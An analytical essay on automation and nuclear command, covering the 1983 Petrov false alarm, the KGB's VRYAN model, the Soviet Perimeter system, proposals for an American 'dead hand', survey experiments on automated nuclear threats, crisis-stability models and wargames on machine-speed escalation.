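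A reviewer who nearly always agrees with a machine may also lose the skill to work without it. This seems likely, but the evidence is weaker than for automation bias, since the interviews record expert opinion and did not test anyone's ability over time. The false-alarm example suggests that reviewers would get little practice. If each period were a day, the system would raise an alarm about once every two and a half years, and an officer might complete a posting without judging one outside an exercise.

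### The Soviet alarm of September 1983

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a siren sounded at Serpukhov-15, a secret Soviet control centre near Moscow, and the word "LAUNCH" lit up in the command post. A satellite had reported a missile leaving Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. Reports of four more launches followed. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the commanding officer on duty, had about ten minutes to judge whether the attack was real, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018). Relations with Washington were very poor, and weeks earlier the Soviet air force had shot down a South Korean airliner.

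In an Associated Press interview published by the Los Angeles Times as *Russian who 'saved the world' recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015), Petrov recalled that his team was close to panic. According to another version of the interview, The Times of Israel's *I realized that I had to make some kind of decision*, he told his commander that the system was giving false information, although he put his chance of being right at only 50/50. Approving the alarm would have been easier. He says in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* that he had all the data to suggest an attack, and that nobody would have said a word against him for reporting one.

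Petrov had information that was not in the satellite data. His superiors had told him many times that an American attack would be massive, so a strike with five missiles made little sense. He also knew the warning system well, because he was a software engineer and deputy head of the department of combat algorithms and spent most of his time refining the system's programs. The system had gone into service in late 1982, before it was fully ready. The ground-based radars also showed no missiles.

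The radars probably helped Petrov less at first than many accounts suggest. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a declassified review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, estimated that radars on the Soviet periphery gave about 13 minutes' warning of American land-based missiles, while satellites and newer long-range radars gave about 30. Even in a real attack, the older radars would have detected nothing for roughly the first quarter of an hour. Physics Today likewise notes that radar would have picked up the missiles only minutes later. Petrov therefore probably relied mostly on the small number of missiles reported and his doubts about the system during his ten minutes.

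Petrov's reasoning from the number of missiles could also have misled him. He assumed that the United States would launch everything at once, but Soviet leaders also feared a sudden strike on their command posts, which might have begun with only a few missiles. He made a reasonable judgment from uncertain evidence, and he was right. The satellite had registered sunlight reflecting off the tops of clouds as missile launches. Programmers later rewrote the software to filter out such reflections.

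Petrov may not have been the only person who could have kept the alarm from starting a nuclear war. The alerts also went automatically to the Soviet General Staff, and the Advisory Board thought that only two or three political leaders could authorise a launch. The BBC calls retaliation almost certain in the political climate of 1983, but nobody can know whether those leaders would have believed the alarm. They would have had ten minutes at most to confer, agree and issue orders, with little time to reconsider the evidence if Petrov had endorsed the alarm.

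Petrov's superiors gave other officers little encouragement to do as he had done. The commander of the missile-defence forces praised him, but investigators then pressed him about why he had not immediately written down what happened. He received no official recognition. He later explained that recognising him would have meant blaming others for the fault, probably including influential scholars who had designed the system.

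### How VRYAN supplied the evidence

Petrov could question the alarm because he had information from outside the satellite system. Soviet leaders assessing the risk of an American first strike may have had fewer independent sources. One of their sources was VRYAN, a computer model that the KGB, the Soviet security service, began using in 1979. Its name was a Russian acronym for "surprise nuclear missile attack". The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board describes the model in detail, though partly from second-hand reports.

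About 200 KGB employees entered data into the model, which contained 40,000 weighted elements covering military, economic and political strength. It rated Soviet power relative to American power, which was fixed at 100. Its experts considered the Soviet Union safe from a first strike at a rating of 60 but preferred 70. By 1984 the rating had fallen to 45. If it dropped below 40, the KGB and military leaders would tell the political leadership that they could not guarantee the country's security. The Politburo, the ruling committee, reportedly received the results every month.

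KGB analysts assumed that the United States might attack if it ever gained decisive superiority, so the model counted Soviet weakness as evidence of danger. Its factors reportedly came from what Soviet specialists thought had been decisive in the Second World War. Nothing in the Board's description suggests that evidence of peaceful American intentions could offset a decline in Soviet power relative to the United States.

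Intelligence collection was selective in the same direction. In 1981 the KGB announced an operation, usually called RYAN, to detect preparations for a Western first strike. The National Security Archive (2018) has published the speeches in which KGB chairman Yuri Andropov explained the operation to his officers. KGB headquarters gave its station in the United States extensive instructions to find evidence of an imminent attack, and the station set up a large VRYAN unit to do so. Officers with such orders have much more reason to report anything suspicious than to report that nothing is happening.

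Some of the false evidence came from the Americans. The FBI noted that US agencies running double agents had supplied documents that could suggest an intention to strike first. Soviet officials also believed that NATO's new Pershing II missiles could travel 2,500 kilometres and reach the Moscow area, and the Nuclear Museum reports that KGB documents from 1983 confirm they believed this. The Board put the missiles' range at 1,800 kilometres. The Board did not know the individual data in the model, so it is unclear how much each error affected the rating.

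It is also unclear how much the model influenced the Politburo. The Board suspected that a seemingly scientific number appealed to leaders who had nearly all trained as engineers, but it found no sign that they tied the model to military plans. According to the Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War*, historians still disagree about how dangerous the period was. *A Cold War Conundrum*, a CIA study, concludes that Soviet fears were closer to genuine than to propaganda.

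VRYAN's rating may have been roughly accurate as a measure of military strength. American simulations suggested that after a surprise attack, Soviet strategic forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the warheads their war plans required. But Soviet vulnerability did not establish that the United States intended to attack. VRYAN's designers built that inference into the model, and a leader who saw only the monthly result could not easily have separated it from the estimate of strength.

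This kind of mistake changes the first number in the false-alarm calculation. Suppose leaders come to think that the chance of attack in a given period is 1 in 100 when it is still 1 in 10,000. They would consider an alarm from the same sensors about 91 per cent likely to be real, when it is about 91 per cent likely to be false. Careful review of the radar data would not correct this, because the error lies in what the leaders believed before the alarm. Current AI systems could spread such an error further. Shanahan warns that mistakes from a flawed model, or from an adversary's manipulation, could pass through several connected systems before they reach a decision-maker.

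### What improves review

Independent data offer the clearest gain. Suppose a second warning system with the same error rates checks every alarm in the example. If its errors are unrelated to those of the first system, it would confirm 980 of the 990 real alarms but only about 10 of the 9,999 false ones, so 99 per cent of confirmed alarms would be real, up from 9 per cent of unchecked ones. If both systems share the same fault and always agree, the figure stays at 9 per cent. If one in ten of the first system's false alarms has a cause that also triggers a false alarm in the second, only about 49 per cent of confirmed alarms are real.

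Training may help, but the evidence for it is less certain. Cadets made fewer errors than the public after wrong AI advice, and Kahn and colleagues suggest that their military and AI education may be the reason. However, the study did not compare trained cadets with untrained ones, so cadets may differ from the public in other ways. The gap also remained after the researchers adjusted for knowledge of AI, which did not predict errors. Horowitz and Kahn's curve suggests that a short introductory course might even move people from distrusting AI to relying on it too much. Practice at the task itself may help more, since people who scored well in the practice rounds switched less often, but this too is only a correlation.

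Telling reviewers how thoroughly a system has been tested can affect how they respond to its advice. Cadets switched their answers after 8.5 per cent of recommendations from a source described as extensively tested and 4.6 per cent from one described as still in testing. The difference was negligible among the public. Kahn and colleagues see this as evidence that cadets calibrate their trust, but the advice was equally likely to be wrong under either description, so the cadets were responding to a label unrelated to accuracy. In a real warning centre, such a label would help only if the tests resembled the actual attack or accident, and nobody can fully test a system against a nuclear war.

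Interface design can help if it makes people do some of the checking themselves. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs prompt people to think critically and verify the output independently. Explanations that are too simple, or that demand too much effort, can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. Officers could record their own assessment before they see the machine's. Both aircraft experiments had every participant do this, so they cannot show how much it helps.

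Reviewers also need to know where their evidence came from and what else it might mean. Shanahan wants explicit disclosure whenever generative AI contributes to an assessment that supports nuclear options. The Advisory Board recommended that analysts set out each major explanation of the evidence, estimate how likely it is, and separately judge how much harm would follow if leaders wrongly rejected it. The Board was criticizing American analysts, who in 1984 had confidently dismissed Soviet fears of war as propaganda and explained away the facts that did not fit.

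NATO had already needed such guidance in November 1983, during a nuclear exercise called Able Archer. Parts of the Soviet forces moved to an unusual level of alert, and the officers in charge of the exercise did not respond. The Board judged that they were right not to respond, but that they had acted on instinct because nobody had told them what such an alert might mean.

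## How automation can make threats more believable

A leader who is free to doubt a warning can stop a launch based on a false alarm, but that freedom also weakens the leader's threats. Retaliating against another nuclear power would invite further strikes on the leader's own country, so a rival may suspect that the leader would hold back. The economist Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) treats this as a problem of commitment. A threat is meant to prevent an act, so once it has failed, carrying it out hurts both sides and no longer prevents anything, and the rival can work this out beforehand. The country making the threat therefore has to show that it would have no choice but to carry it out, or that backing down would do it serious harm. American troops in Europe acted as a "trip wire" because any war there would involve the United States whether or not it wished to fight.

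A government that says only that it may retaliate admits that it can still choose not to. Schelling argued that such a threat can work if the outcome is partly outside the threatener's control, and he called this a threat that leaves something to chance. If a man in a rowing boat tells his companion that he will capsize it and drown them both, nobody believes him. But if he starts rocking the boat, his companion has a reason to give in, because the boat may tip over even if neither of them wants it to.

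Schelling defines brinkmanship as deliberately creating a risk of war that the threatener does not completely control. He compares the brink to a curved slope that gets steeper towards the chasm, where a person may slip despite every effort not to. In a real crisis the risk comes from false alarms, misread intentions, officers acting on delegated authority, and hurried decisions that depend on who happens to be in the room. A limited war can frighten even an opponent who expects to win it, because any fighting between nuclear powers might escalate beyond either side's control.

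Schelling also imagined a box containing a roulette wheel that spins once a day, with a known chance of setting off total war each time. The owner cannot stop it until the other side meets his demands. Schelling thought a more automatic box would give the enemy less reason to test the owner's nerve, which would shorten the danger. But the box is dangerous from the moment it starts, so the daily chance has to be small. At 1 per cent a day, an enemy that needs a week to comply faces about a 7 per cent chance of war in the meantime, which rises to 79 per cent if the daily chance is 20 per cent.

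Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, apply this reasoning to automated launch. Other ways of making a nuclear threat believable, such as public warnings, forces on high alert or authority delegated to junior officers, still require a person to choose to fire. A program launches when its conditions are met, even if launching has become irrational. They compare this to a game of chicken in which one driver throws the steering wheel out of the car. People still have to design the system, switch it on and perhaps refrain from overriding it, but automation moves most of the choice to an earlier time, when the threatener has more to gain by looking resolute.

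### The Soviet Perimeter system

The Soviet Union came closest to building such a machine with Perimeter, its partly automated system for retaliating after the leadership's death. It was informally known as Dead Hand and, according to West Hawaii Today (2012), went on combat duty in 1985. Most of what outsiders know comes from a few people who worked on it. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, drew on interviews with its designers and operators, and American officials corroborated key details. Thompson (2009), in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, interviewed Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet colonel who had helped to perfect it. Their accounts combine into this sequence:

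1. In a crisis, the General Staff, the highest Soviet military body, switches the system on by sending a message to a special radio station. The message contains part of the codes that unlock the missiles.
2. Seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors monitor for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.
3. If the sensors register an explosion, the system tests its links to the General Staff. If the links work and no further signs of attack appear for a time, the system shuts down, because surviving officials can give the order themselves.
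4. If the links are dead, authority to launch passes to whoever is on duty in a protected bunker.
5. A launch order then goes out by radio to communications rockets as far as 600 miles away. They fly over the missile fields for about 30 minutes, broadcasting signals that fire the missiles without any action by local crews.

The wait in the third step was probably between 15 minutes and an hour, according to Thompson's article, quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*. The evidence is best for the last step, because American intelligence tracked a test of it. On 13 November 1984, the Soviet Union fired two long-range missiles 40 minutes apart. By Blair's account, the first was a communications rocket that relayed a launch order from space to the second, an SS-18 in a silo in Kazakhstan, which then flew to a test area in Kamchatka.

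The accounts conflict over the fourth step, which matters most for human control. Blair writes that a small team only had to carry out certain mechanical procedures and that the rest was "totally automated". Thompson writes that the person in the bunker decides, and that this person might be a senior minister sent there during the crisis or a 25-year-old junior officer. Both accounts may describe the same arrangement, since a crew trained to follow a checklist could treat the decision as a procedure. Thompson asked Yarynich what he would do alone in the bunker, and Yarynich could not say whether he would launch.

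If Thompson is right, Perimeter kept a human in the loop, but human control would have been weak, because the officer would have known only that the sensors had registered explosions and that Moscow was silent, and would have had nobody left to consult. Even this officer would have weakened deterrence, because a rival that knew of the system could still hope that the officer would refuse.

American officials could not weigh that possibility if they had never heard of Perimeter. Thompson found that former top officials at the State Department and the White House did not know about it, although Blair and Yarynich had been writing about it since 1993. *Mertvaya Ruka. Perfect* (2009), a blog post that reproduces part of Thompson's article, quotes James Woolsey, a former CIA director, as hoping that the Soviets had been "more sensible than that". While Perimeter stayed secret, it added some risk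 of an accidental launch without making an American attack any less attractive.

In The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009), Thompson gives three reasons why the Soviets kept Perimeter secret. They were secretive in general, they feared that the United States would find a way to disable the system if it knew about it, and they had also built it to deter themselves. Thompson found the third reason the most interesting. According to WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*, two of his sources, Yarynich and Zheleznyakov, told him that the system was meant to restrain Soviet leaders who might launch too early in a crisis. A leader who was sure of retaliation could wait out an alarm like the one Petrov judged in 1983, since he would lose little by waiting if the alarm proved real.

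Perimeter could serve this purpose without the Americans knowing about it. If the claim is true, automating the last step in the chain also gave leaders more time to think. But the claim comes from men with a stake in how history judges their work, and no public evidence shows that any Soviet leader waited longer because Perimeter existed.

The United States had a similar arrangement that relied more on people. Blair reports that American commanders had authority to order retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil, which are roughly the conditions built into Perimeter. Variants of this arrangement existed from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s. They made retaliation possible even if the president was dead, but did not commit the country to it, because each commander could still hesitate.

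### The proposal for an American equivalent

The American deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argue in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* that the United States might need an automated system too, because the time available to decide on a response is shrinking. A hypersonic cruise missile might strike six minutes after launch, and new Russian cruise missiles are hard to detect. If an enemy believed it could strike before the president could respond, the American threat to retaliate would lose its credibility.

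They describe three traditional ways to respond and find drawbacks in each. The United States could build forces able to survive a surprise attack, but it would have to accept many American deaths before it responded. It could strike first when intelligence indicated an imminent attack, or place fast missiles near its adversaries to try to push them into arms control. Their fourth option is a nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) system based on AI. The president would decide in advance how to answer each kind of attack, and the software would detect an attack, select the matching response and direct the launch.

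Such a system would go further than the Soviet Union's Perimeter, which was supposed to act only after contact with the leadership was lost. In Thompson's account, a person then gave the order. The proposed software would assess the incoming threat and choose the response even while the president was alive and in contact, with no human judgment between the warning and the launch.

Lowther and McGiffin are more hesitant than their title suggests. They concede that AI fails often and that a machine cannot learn nuclear war by repetition, as one learned the board game Go. At one point they suggest that AI is best suited to helping people detect an attack and choose a planned option. They also say that the shortage of time concerns them more than whether Washington adopts this remedy. Press coverage left out most of these qualifications. *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019), in the Bulletin of the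 Atomic Scientists, summarized the proposal as giving AI control over the launch button.

O'Brien (2019) published a detailed reply, *Whither Skynet?*, within a month. He denies that the new Russian weapons change much. The Avangard glide vehicle is slower than an ordinary ballistic missile over a long flight, so it gives leaders more warning, although they may not know where it will land. The nuclear-powered Poseidon torpedo can threaten ports but not inland targets such as Offutt Air Force Base in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired at Washington from submarines offshore are a real danger, but have been for decades. Some American missile submarines are always at sea, so an attacker who destroyed the capital would still face retaliation.

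O'Brien also doubts that the software would have reliable data. The enemy would feed false data to American sensors before a war, then attack the satellites and communications that carried the data once fighting began. A launch system would therefore have to act on partly false and incomplete information, unlike a Go program, which always has the full position on the board. He prefers cheaper ways to keep a person in command, including mobile command posts, sealed instructions aboard submarines, and mid-air refuelling for the president's aircraft. AI would sort intelligence and support the decision, but a person would make it.

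His point about submarines is the strongest objection to automation. The machine is worth its risks only if the enemy doubts that the United States could retaliate after losing its leaders, and submarines with orders for that situation already remove much of that doubt. Lowther and McGiffin might reply that submarines need an order from somebody, and that an enemy may hope to prevent it. Sealed orders would meet that objection without a computer, but officers might refuse to carry them out, which is the problem automation is supposed to solve.

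### Three survey experiments

No state has openly used an automated launch system to coerce another, so we cannot tell from history whether the tactic works. Schwartz and Horowitz tested it with surveys in Britain. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, after the war in Ukraine had ended with Russia holding much of the country's east. In the scenario, Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces, and says that Russia's radars and satellites could detect any such attack. This first version of the scenario does not mention using nuclear weapons.

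Participants then read a second version with an explicit threat that Russia would launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign of NATO missiles or strike aircraft. Some participants read that Putin would make the final decision, and others read that a computer would, with AI systems launching the weapon automatically. After each version, participants estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, and said whether they would support crossing it.

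The first experiment, in September 2023, had 800 participants from the British public. Automating the threat, rather than leaving it under Putin's control, raised their average estimate of the chance of nuclear use by 12.3 percentage points. It also hardened opposition to crossing the line, with 20 per cent strongly opposed when the threat was automated and 10.9 per cent when Putin controlled it. The belief that Russia would carry out its threat explained only about a quarter of this increase in opposition. Participants' estimate of the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon by accident, even if NATO respected the line, also rose by more than 13 percentage points.

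Explicit threats also had large effects, whether a person or a machine controlled the launch. They raised the share of participants who thought nuclear use was likely from 35 to 56 per cent and lowered support for crossing the line from 54 to 45 per cent. They also made people more willing to raise defence spending and less willing to give up British nuclear weapons. Automation did not significantly increase these reactions beyond what Putin's explicit threat had already produced.

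In February 2024 Schwartz and Horowitz repeated the test on about 1,060 people, but removed the sentences about who would make the final decision, because a real system might include an override. Automation still made the threat more believable, but its effect on willingness to cross the line was no longer statistically significant. Perhaps people yield to a machine only when they think nobody can stop it. The difference between the two studies could also be due to chance.

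The third experiment, in October 2024, used the milder wording with 117 members of the House of Commons. Every MP read the ambiguous version first, then both explicit versions in random order.

| Version the MPs read | Average estimate of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | Opposition to crossing it, on a seven-point scale | Average estimate of accidental use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous threat | 34.3% | 2.5 | not reported |
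| Explicit threat, Putin in control | 38.5% | 2.8 | 26.3% |
| Explicit threat, automated | 39.1% | 3.0 | 28.2% |

Automating the threat only slightly raised the MPs' estimates of how likely Russia was to carry it out and how likely an accident was, and neither rise was statistically significant. Yet the MPs were about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. The MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for an unfamiliar machine that nobody could bargain with, and therefore more anxious to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought that voters would more readily excuse them for backing down if the machine was unprecedented.

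The result depends on only ten or eleven MPs, 9 per cent of the 117. Automation accounted for most of the change when Schwartz and Horowitz divided the MPs into those who supported crossing the line and those who did not, but not on the full scale, where making the threat explicit raised opposition by 0.39 points and automating it added only 0.18. The finding is suggestive, but a weak basis for predicting how a cabinet would behave.

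Survey scenarios like this one, called vignettes, are good at isolating the effect of one detail, because participants read stories that are otherwise identical, but they are much less good at reproducing a crisis. The MPs had no allies to consult, no intelligence to question and no cities at risk. They could not negotiate, probe the system or attack it. They may also have treated the difference between the two explicit threats as important because they read one right after the other, although Schwartz and Horowitz cite research suggesting that designs like theirs seldom distort results much.

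The scenario also removed the hardest part of making such a threat, which is proving that the automated system is on. Participants read that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed Putin's order and, in the automated version, that the launch system was on. A real government would have to find this out for itself. It could not see from outside whether a launch program was running or who could stop it, the way a driver in a game of chicken can see the other driver's steering wheel land on the road. The government making the threat would also be tempted to bluff by announcing an automatic system and secretly keeping an off switch, since that would bring much of the leverage with less of the danger. Schwartz and Horowitz accept that doubt about whether a system is on could reduce its effect, but leave the question of how much to future research.

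### When false launches cost leverage

Schelling notes that a threat of massive destruction may deter an enemy only if it also implies a promise not to destroy him if he complies. A machine that might launch anyway weakens that promise, so the greater fear of accidents can make the threat less effective.

The condition for deterrence extends to any demand, with *p* as the risk of a nuclear strike if the target resists, *q* the risk if it complies and *L* still its loss from a strike. If the stake it would give up is worth *S* to it, resisting is worth *S* − *p* × *L* on average and complying is worth −*q* × *L*. The target therefore yields only if

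*S* < (*p* − *q*) × *L*.

The right-hand side is the threatener's leverage, the largest stake the threatener can extract. Schelling's condition for an effective threat is the special case in which *q* is zero. If a strike would harm the target 100 times as much as losing the stake, any risk above 1 per cent is enough, so the threatener needs far less than a machine that makes retaliation certain.

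Now suppose that the machine launches by mistake during the crisis with probability *f*, whatever the target does. If it does not, it launches with probability *r* when the target resists. Then *q* = *f* and *p* = *f* + (1 − *f*) × *r*, so

*p* − *q* = (1 − *f*) × *r*.

Automation raises leverage by raising *r*, and false launches lower it by raising *f*. The invented figures below set *L* at 1,000.

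| Who or what controls the launch | *r* | *f* | *p* | *q* | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A leader who would probably hold back | 30% | 1% | 31% | 1% | 297 |
| A reliable machine | 90% | 1% | 90% | 1% | 891 |
| A machine prone to false launches | 90% | 40% | 94% | 40% | 540 |
| A machine very prone to false launches | 90% | 70% | 97% | 70% | 270 |

The machine in the last row has the highest *p* but the least leverage. It will almost certainly strike if the target resists, but it will probably strike even if the target complies, so the target gains little by complying. A target that valued the stake at 280 would give it up to the hesitant leader but not to this machine.

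The risk of a false launch builds up while a system stays on. At 2 per cent a day, the chance of at least one false launch over 60 days is about 70 per cent. A threatener could limit the risk by using the machine only briefly, but the target would then have a reason to stall.

The result also depends on how believable the human threat was. If the target sees a 30 per cent chance that a human leader would launch, even a poor machine adds leverage. If the target puts that chance at 85 per cent, the machine in the example gives less leverage than the leader would once its false-launch risk passes about 6.5 per cent. Automation therefore most helps a state making a threat that nobody would otherwise believe, such as a nuclear threat in support of a conquest.

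By this formula, automation should have given Russia no extra leverage in the surveys, yet both the public and the MPs became less willing to cross the line. In the first experiment, automation raised the public's estimate of *p* by 12.3 points and its estimate of *q* by over 13, so the gap between them shrank slightly. Among the MPs, the gap was 12.2 points with Putin in control and 10.9 with the machine, although that difference is too small to mean much.

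Averages from two survey questions are only a rough guide to *p* and *q*, but they suggest that many participants did not subtract one risk from the other. They may have reacted to the total danger and backed away from a frightening machine without considering how much safer that would make them. This fits the explanation that people facing great uncertainty try to avoid the worst outcome. It also means a threatener might benefit from a machine's unreliability for a while.

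A government with days to think, and staff to work out the risks, would be more likely to notice that complying still left it exposed to a false alarm. The threatener could offer to switch the machine off as soon as the target complied, but the target would have to believe that the machine really was off. If the target did not believe this, it would have less reason to comply and more reason to try to disable the machine before a false alarm set it off.

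## How delegation changes incentives in a crisis

A state that fears a rival's launch machine, and cannot persuade the rival to switch it off, has a reason to attack first. How strong that reason is depends on a comparison between two bad outcomes. If a leader strikes first, some of the enemy's weapons survive and hit back, causing a loss of *L*₁. If the leader waits and the enemy strikes, the loss is *L*₂, which is usually larger because the enemy's whole force arrives. If the leader waits and no attack comes, there is no loss. Let *P* be the leader's estimate of the chance that the enemy will attack, which is a different quantity from the *p* in the earlier formulas. The leader strikes first if

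*P* × *L*₂ > *L*₁.

Suppose *L*₁ is 600 and *L*₂ is 1,000. The leader then strikes once *P* exceeds *L*₁ divided by *L*₂, or 60 per cent. If striking first would not reduce the loss, *L*₁ equals *L*₂, and even a near-certain attack does not justify a strike.

The condition omits, among other things, a leader's horror of starting a nuclear war and every option between striking and waiting. In *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, Powell (1989) accepts its basic logic that a first strike can seem the least bad choice if going first has an advantage and war seems likely enough. But he also identifies crises that stay completely stable despite a first-strike advantage, and warns against treating that advantage as all that matters.

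Each side's *P* also depends on what it thinks the other side fears. *Risk Factors of Situational Awareness Technology and Strategic Stability*, by Hersman, Younis and colleagues, quotes Schelling, who tied crisis stability to this fear, since a side that expects a nuclear attack may launch one itself to avoid being hit first. Canavan (2001), in *Analysis of Decisions in Multilateral Engagements*, a paper from the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, models this fear for two equal sides. In one case, a side's loss is 0.33 if it strikes first, 0.38 if it does nothing and 0.74 if it is struck first. Doing nothing counts as a loss because the model includes damage that a side wanted to inflict but did not. Striking first is only 0.05 better than peace. But each side knows that the other sees the same small gain, so in practice it compares the 0.33 loss from striking first with the 0.74 loss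 from being struck first.

In this model, uncertainty about who would strike first holds both sides back. With even odds, each side would lose 0.535 on average in a crisis, which is worse than doing nothing. A side would have to be more than 88 per cent sure of going first to have any incentive to strike. Faster machines could remove this restraint if one side came to believe that they would always let it strike first.

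### What happens to each term

Suppose Country A gives a machine control of its nuclear retaliation, and Country B must decide whether to strike A first. The figures below are invented, and *L*₂ is fixed at 1,000.

| B's view of the situation | *P* | *L*₁ | *P* needed for a strike | Does B strike? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's leaders control retaliation and might be killed first | 30% | 600 | 60% | No |
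| A's machine makes retaliation almost certain | 30% | 900 | 90% | No |
| The machine might also launch by mistake | 70% | 900 | 90% | No |
| It might launch by mistake, but B thinks it can disable the machine | 70% | 500 | 50% | Yes |

The second row shows the argument for a system like Perimeter. Killing A's leaders would no longer spare B most of the retaliation, so *L*₁ rises and B needs to be much surer of an attack before it strikes. In the third row, B fears the machine but still has little to gain by going first, so it would strike only if *P* passed 90 per cent. The last row is the dangerous one, because B has both a reason to fear the machine and a way to deal with it.

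How far *P* rises depends on what triggers the machine. If its sensors work, a machine that reacts only to nuclear explosions on A's soil gives B little to fear as long as B does not attack. One that launches on warning could turn a radar fault into an attack. Trusting a machine to retaliate could also make A's leaders less hasty, as some of Perimeter's builders claimed. But B would have to know how A's software works to judge the risk, and is more likely to plan for the worst if it doesn't. Chyba (2020), in *New Technologies & Strategic Stability*, points out that a rival can watch missile-defence tests, whereas a government's advances in AI are likely to stay invisible until it uses them, and perhaps afterwards.

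If A's weapons or software get faster, B has less time to correct its estimate, even if B's own command system has not changed. Suppose an alarm has pushed *P* to 75 per cent, and B would strike at anything over 60. A second sensor, which is right nine times in ten, shows no attack. The odds of an attack fall from 3 to 1 in favour to 3 to 1 against, so *P* drops to 25 per cent and B waits. But if reading the second sensor takes five minutes and B must decide within three, B strikes on the first estimate. Petrov's superiors had a similar problem in 1983.

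### When two automated systems react to each other

Automated systems on two sides could also escalate a crisis without anyone first weighing the losses, because each responds to what the other has just done. The usual comparison is with the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged within minutes and recovered most of the loss soon afterwards.

The two federal market regulators later reported that a large fund had started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold at a pace set by recent trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency trading programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. This raised the volume, which made the fund's program sell faster. The slide in futures ended after an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading for five seconds. In other explanations, the fund's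 sale matters less, and prosecutors later charged a British trader with placing fake orders that they said had contributed to the crash. In the regulators' account, though, the crash came from the interaction of programs that each worked as designed.

A military version needs only two programs that each reply a little harder than the last action they detected. If A's replies are *a* times as strong as B's actions, and B's replies are *b* times as strong as A's, each full exchange multiplies the strength of the action by *a* × *b*. If both reply at 1.2 times the previous strength, the action grows by 44 per cent with each exchange and is about six times as strong after five. If both reply at 0.9 times, it shrinks to about a third after five exchanges. Escalation can happen even if neither programmer wrote anything reckless, and testing either system alone would not reveal the problem.

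Chyba draws on a theory of industrial accidents to explain why people may be unable to stop such a process. Serious failures are especially likely in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and too quickly for anyone to intervene. The nuclear alert system of 1962 had some of these features without AI. The roundtable introduction *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* recounts how a bear entered a military base near Duluth, Minnesota, during the Cuban missile crisis and set off alerts at other bases in the region. At Volk airfield in Wisconsin, the alarm announcing the start of a war sounded by mistake. An officer recognised the error before nuclear-armed interceptors took off.

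The comparison with markets understates some risks and overstates others. An exchange can pause all trading at once and later cancel bad trades, but nobody can halt two rival navies or undo the sinking of a ship. Trading programs also interact every day, so their owners can learn how they affect each other, while rival military systems may not fully interact until a crisis. On the other hand, ships and aircraft take minutes or hours to get into position, far longer than a computer takes to place an order, so commanders have more chances to step in. A skirmish between drones also does not lead to a nuclear launch unless someone has connected the two systems or a leader misreads what happened.

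Misreading may be the more likely route to escalation. *Impact of Unmanned Systems to Escalation Dynamics*, from CNA, an American research organisation that works for the military, finds that states have no settled thresholds for uncrewed vehicles. In 2016 China seized an American underwater drone, calling it a hazard to navigation, and the United States called the seizure unlawful. Two governments could argue about such a seizure for days, but an automated escort would need a rule for it beforehand, which the other side would not know. CNA also thinks that states may be more willing to take deliberate risks when none of their own people are in danger.

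### The RAND wargame

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a wargame that RAND used to explore these problems. In the scenario, as its lead author Yuna Wong explains in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), China was the dominant power in its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and all four had AI and autonomous systems. Wong wanted to know whether decisions at machine speed could make a conflict escalate at machine speed. In this game, the speed of the autonomous systems did lead to escalation, which the players had not intended.

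Players also signaled resolve and commitment by changing how freely their systems could act, much as a threatener might hand a launch decision to a machine. A rival could easily miss such a signal, since a ship with its weapons on automatic may look the same from a distance as one whose crew controls them. A rival that does notice has to decide whether the setting is a warning or a preparation to fire.

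RAND judges that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding deterrence signals, especially signs that an opponent wants to de-escalate. Suppose a commander pulls ships back from a disputed reef. A human opponent might see a concession, while software built to track threats might record only that the ships had moved into a firing position. Remote weapons operators have a related difficulty. Breaking Defense (2024), reporting on a later exercise simulating a US-China crisis in the South China Sea, notes that remote control sharply limits what operators can perceive even when the link is working.

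The report's most useful idea is that the mix of humans and machines on each side affects how a conflict escalates. One side may let machines decide while the other relies on people, and either side may put crews or only equipment at risk. In the report's game, crewed systems seemed to deter better than uncrewed ones, perhaps because attacking them would kill people. But players did not necessarily see a switch to uncrewed systems as a sign of weaker commitment to allies.

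This was one exploratory game, so it cannot show how often machine speed would cause escalation or how much of the game's escalation was due to speed. A separate commentary, RAND (2020), argues that autonomous weapons would also make crises between the United States and Russia less stable, but it includes no experiment of its own.

### Games with random assignment

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, objected that nobody had tested such claims. Its *Algorithmic Stability* describes two exercises from early 2023 with 29 players, all with at least ten years of national security experience. The players advised Green State, whose ally Orange State was in a maritime dispute with Purple State. Green and Purple both had nuclear weapons that could survive a first strike. The organisers randomly split the players into two groups and told only one group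 how Purple's AI capabilities compared with Green's. The briefings were otherwise identical.

The crisis had three rounds, and Purple's moves followed a script that the players did not know about. In the first round, the players chose three responses from a menu of 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options. In the second, Purple's cruise missiles hit an airfield and a naval base in Orange State, killing four Green advisers. In the third, Purple attacked both countries with conventional weapons, hitting targets that included Green's early-warning radars and intelligence satellites, and threatened to use nuclear weapons.

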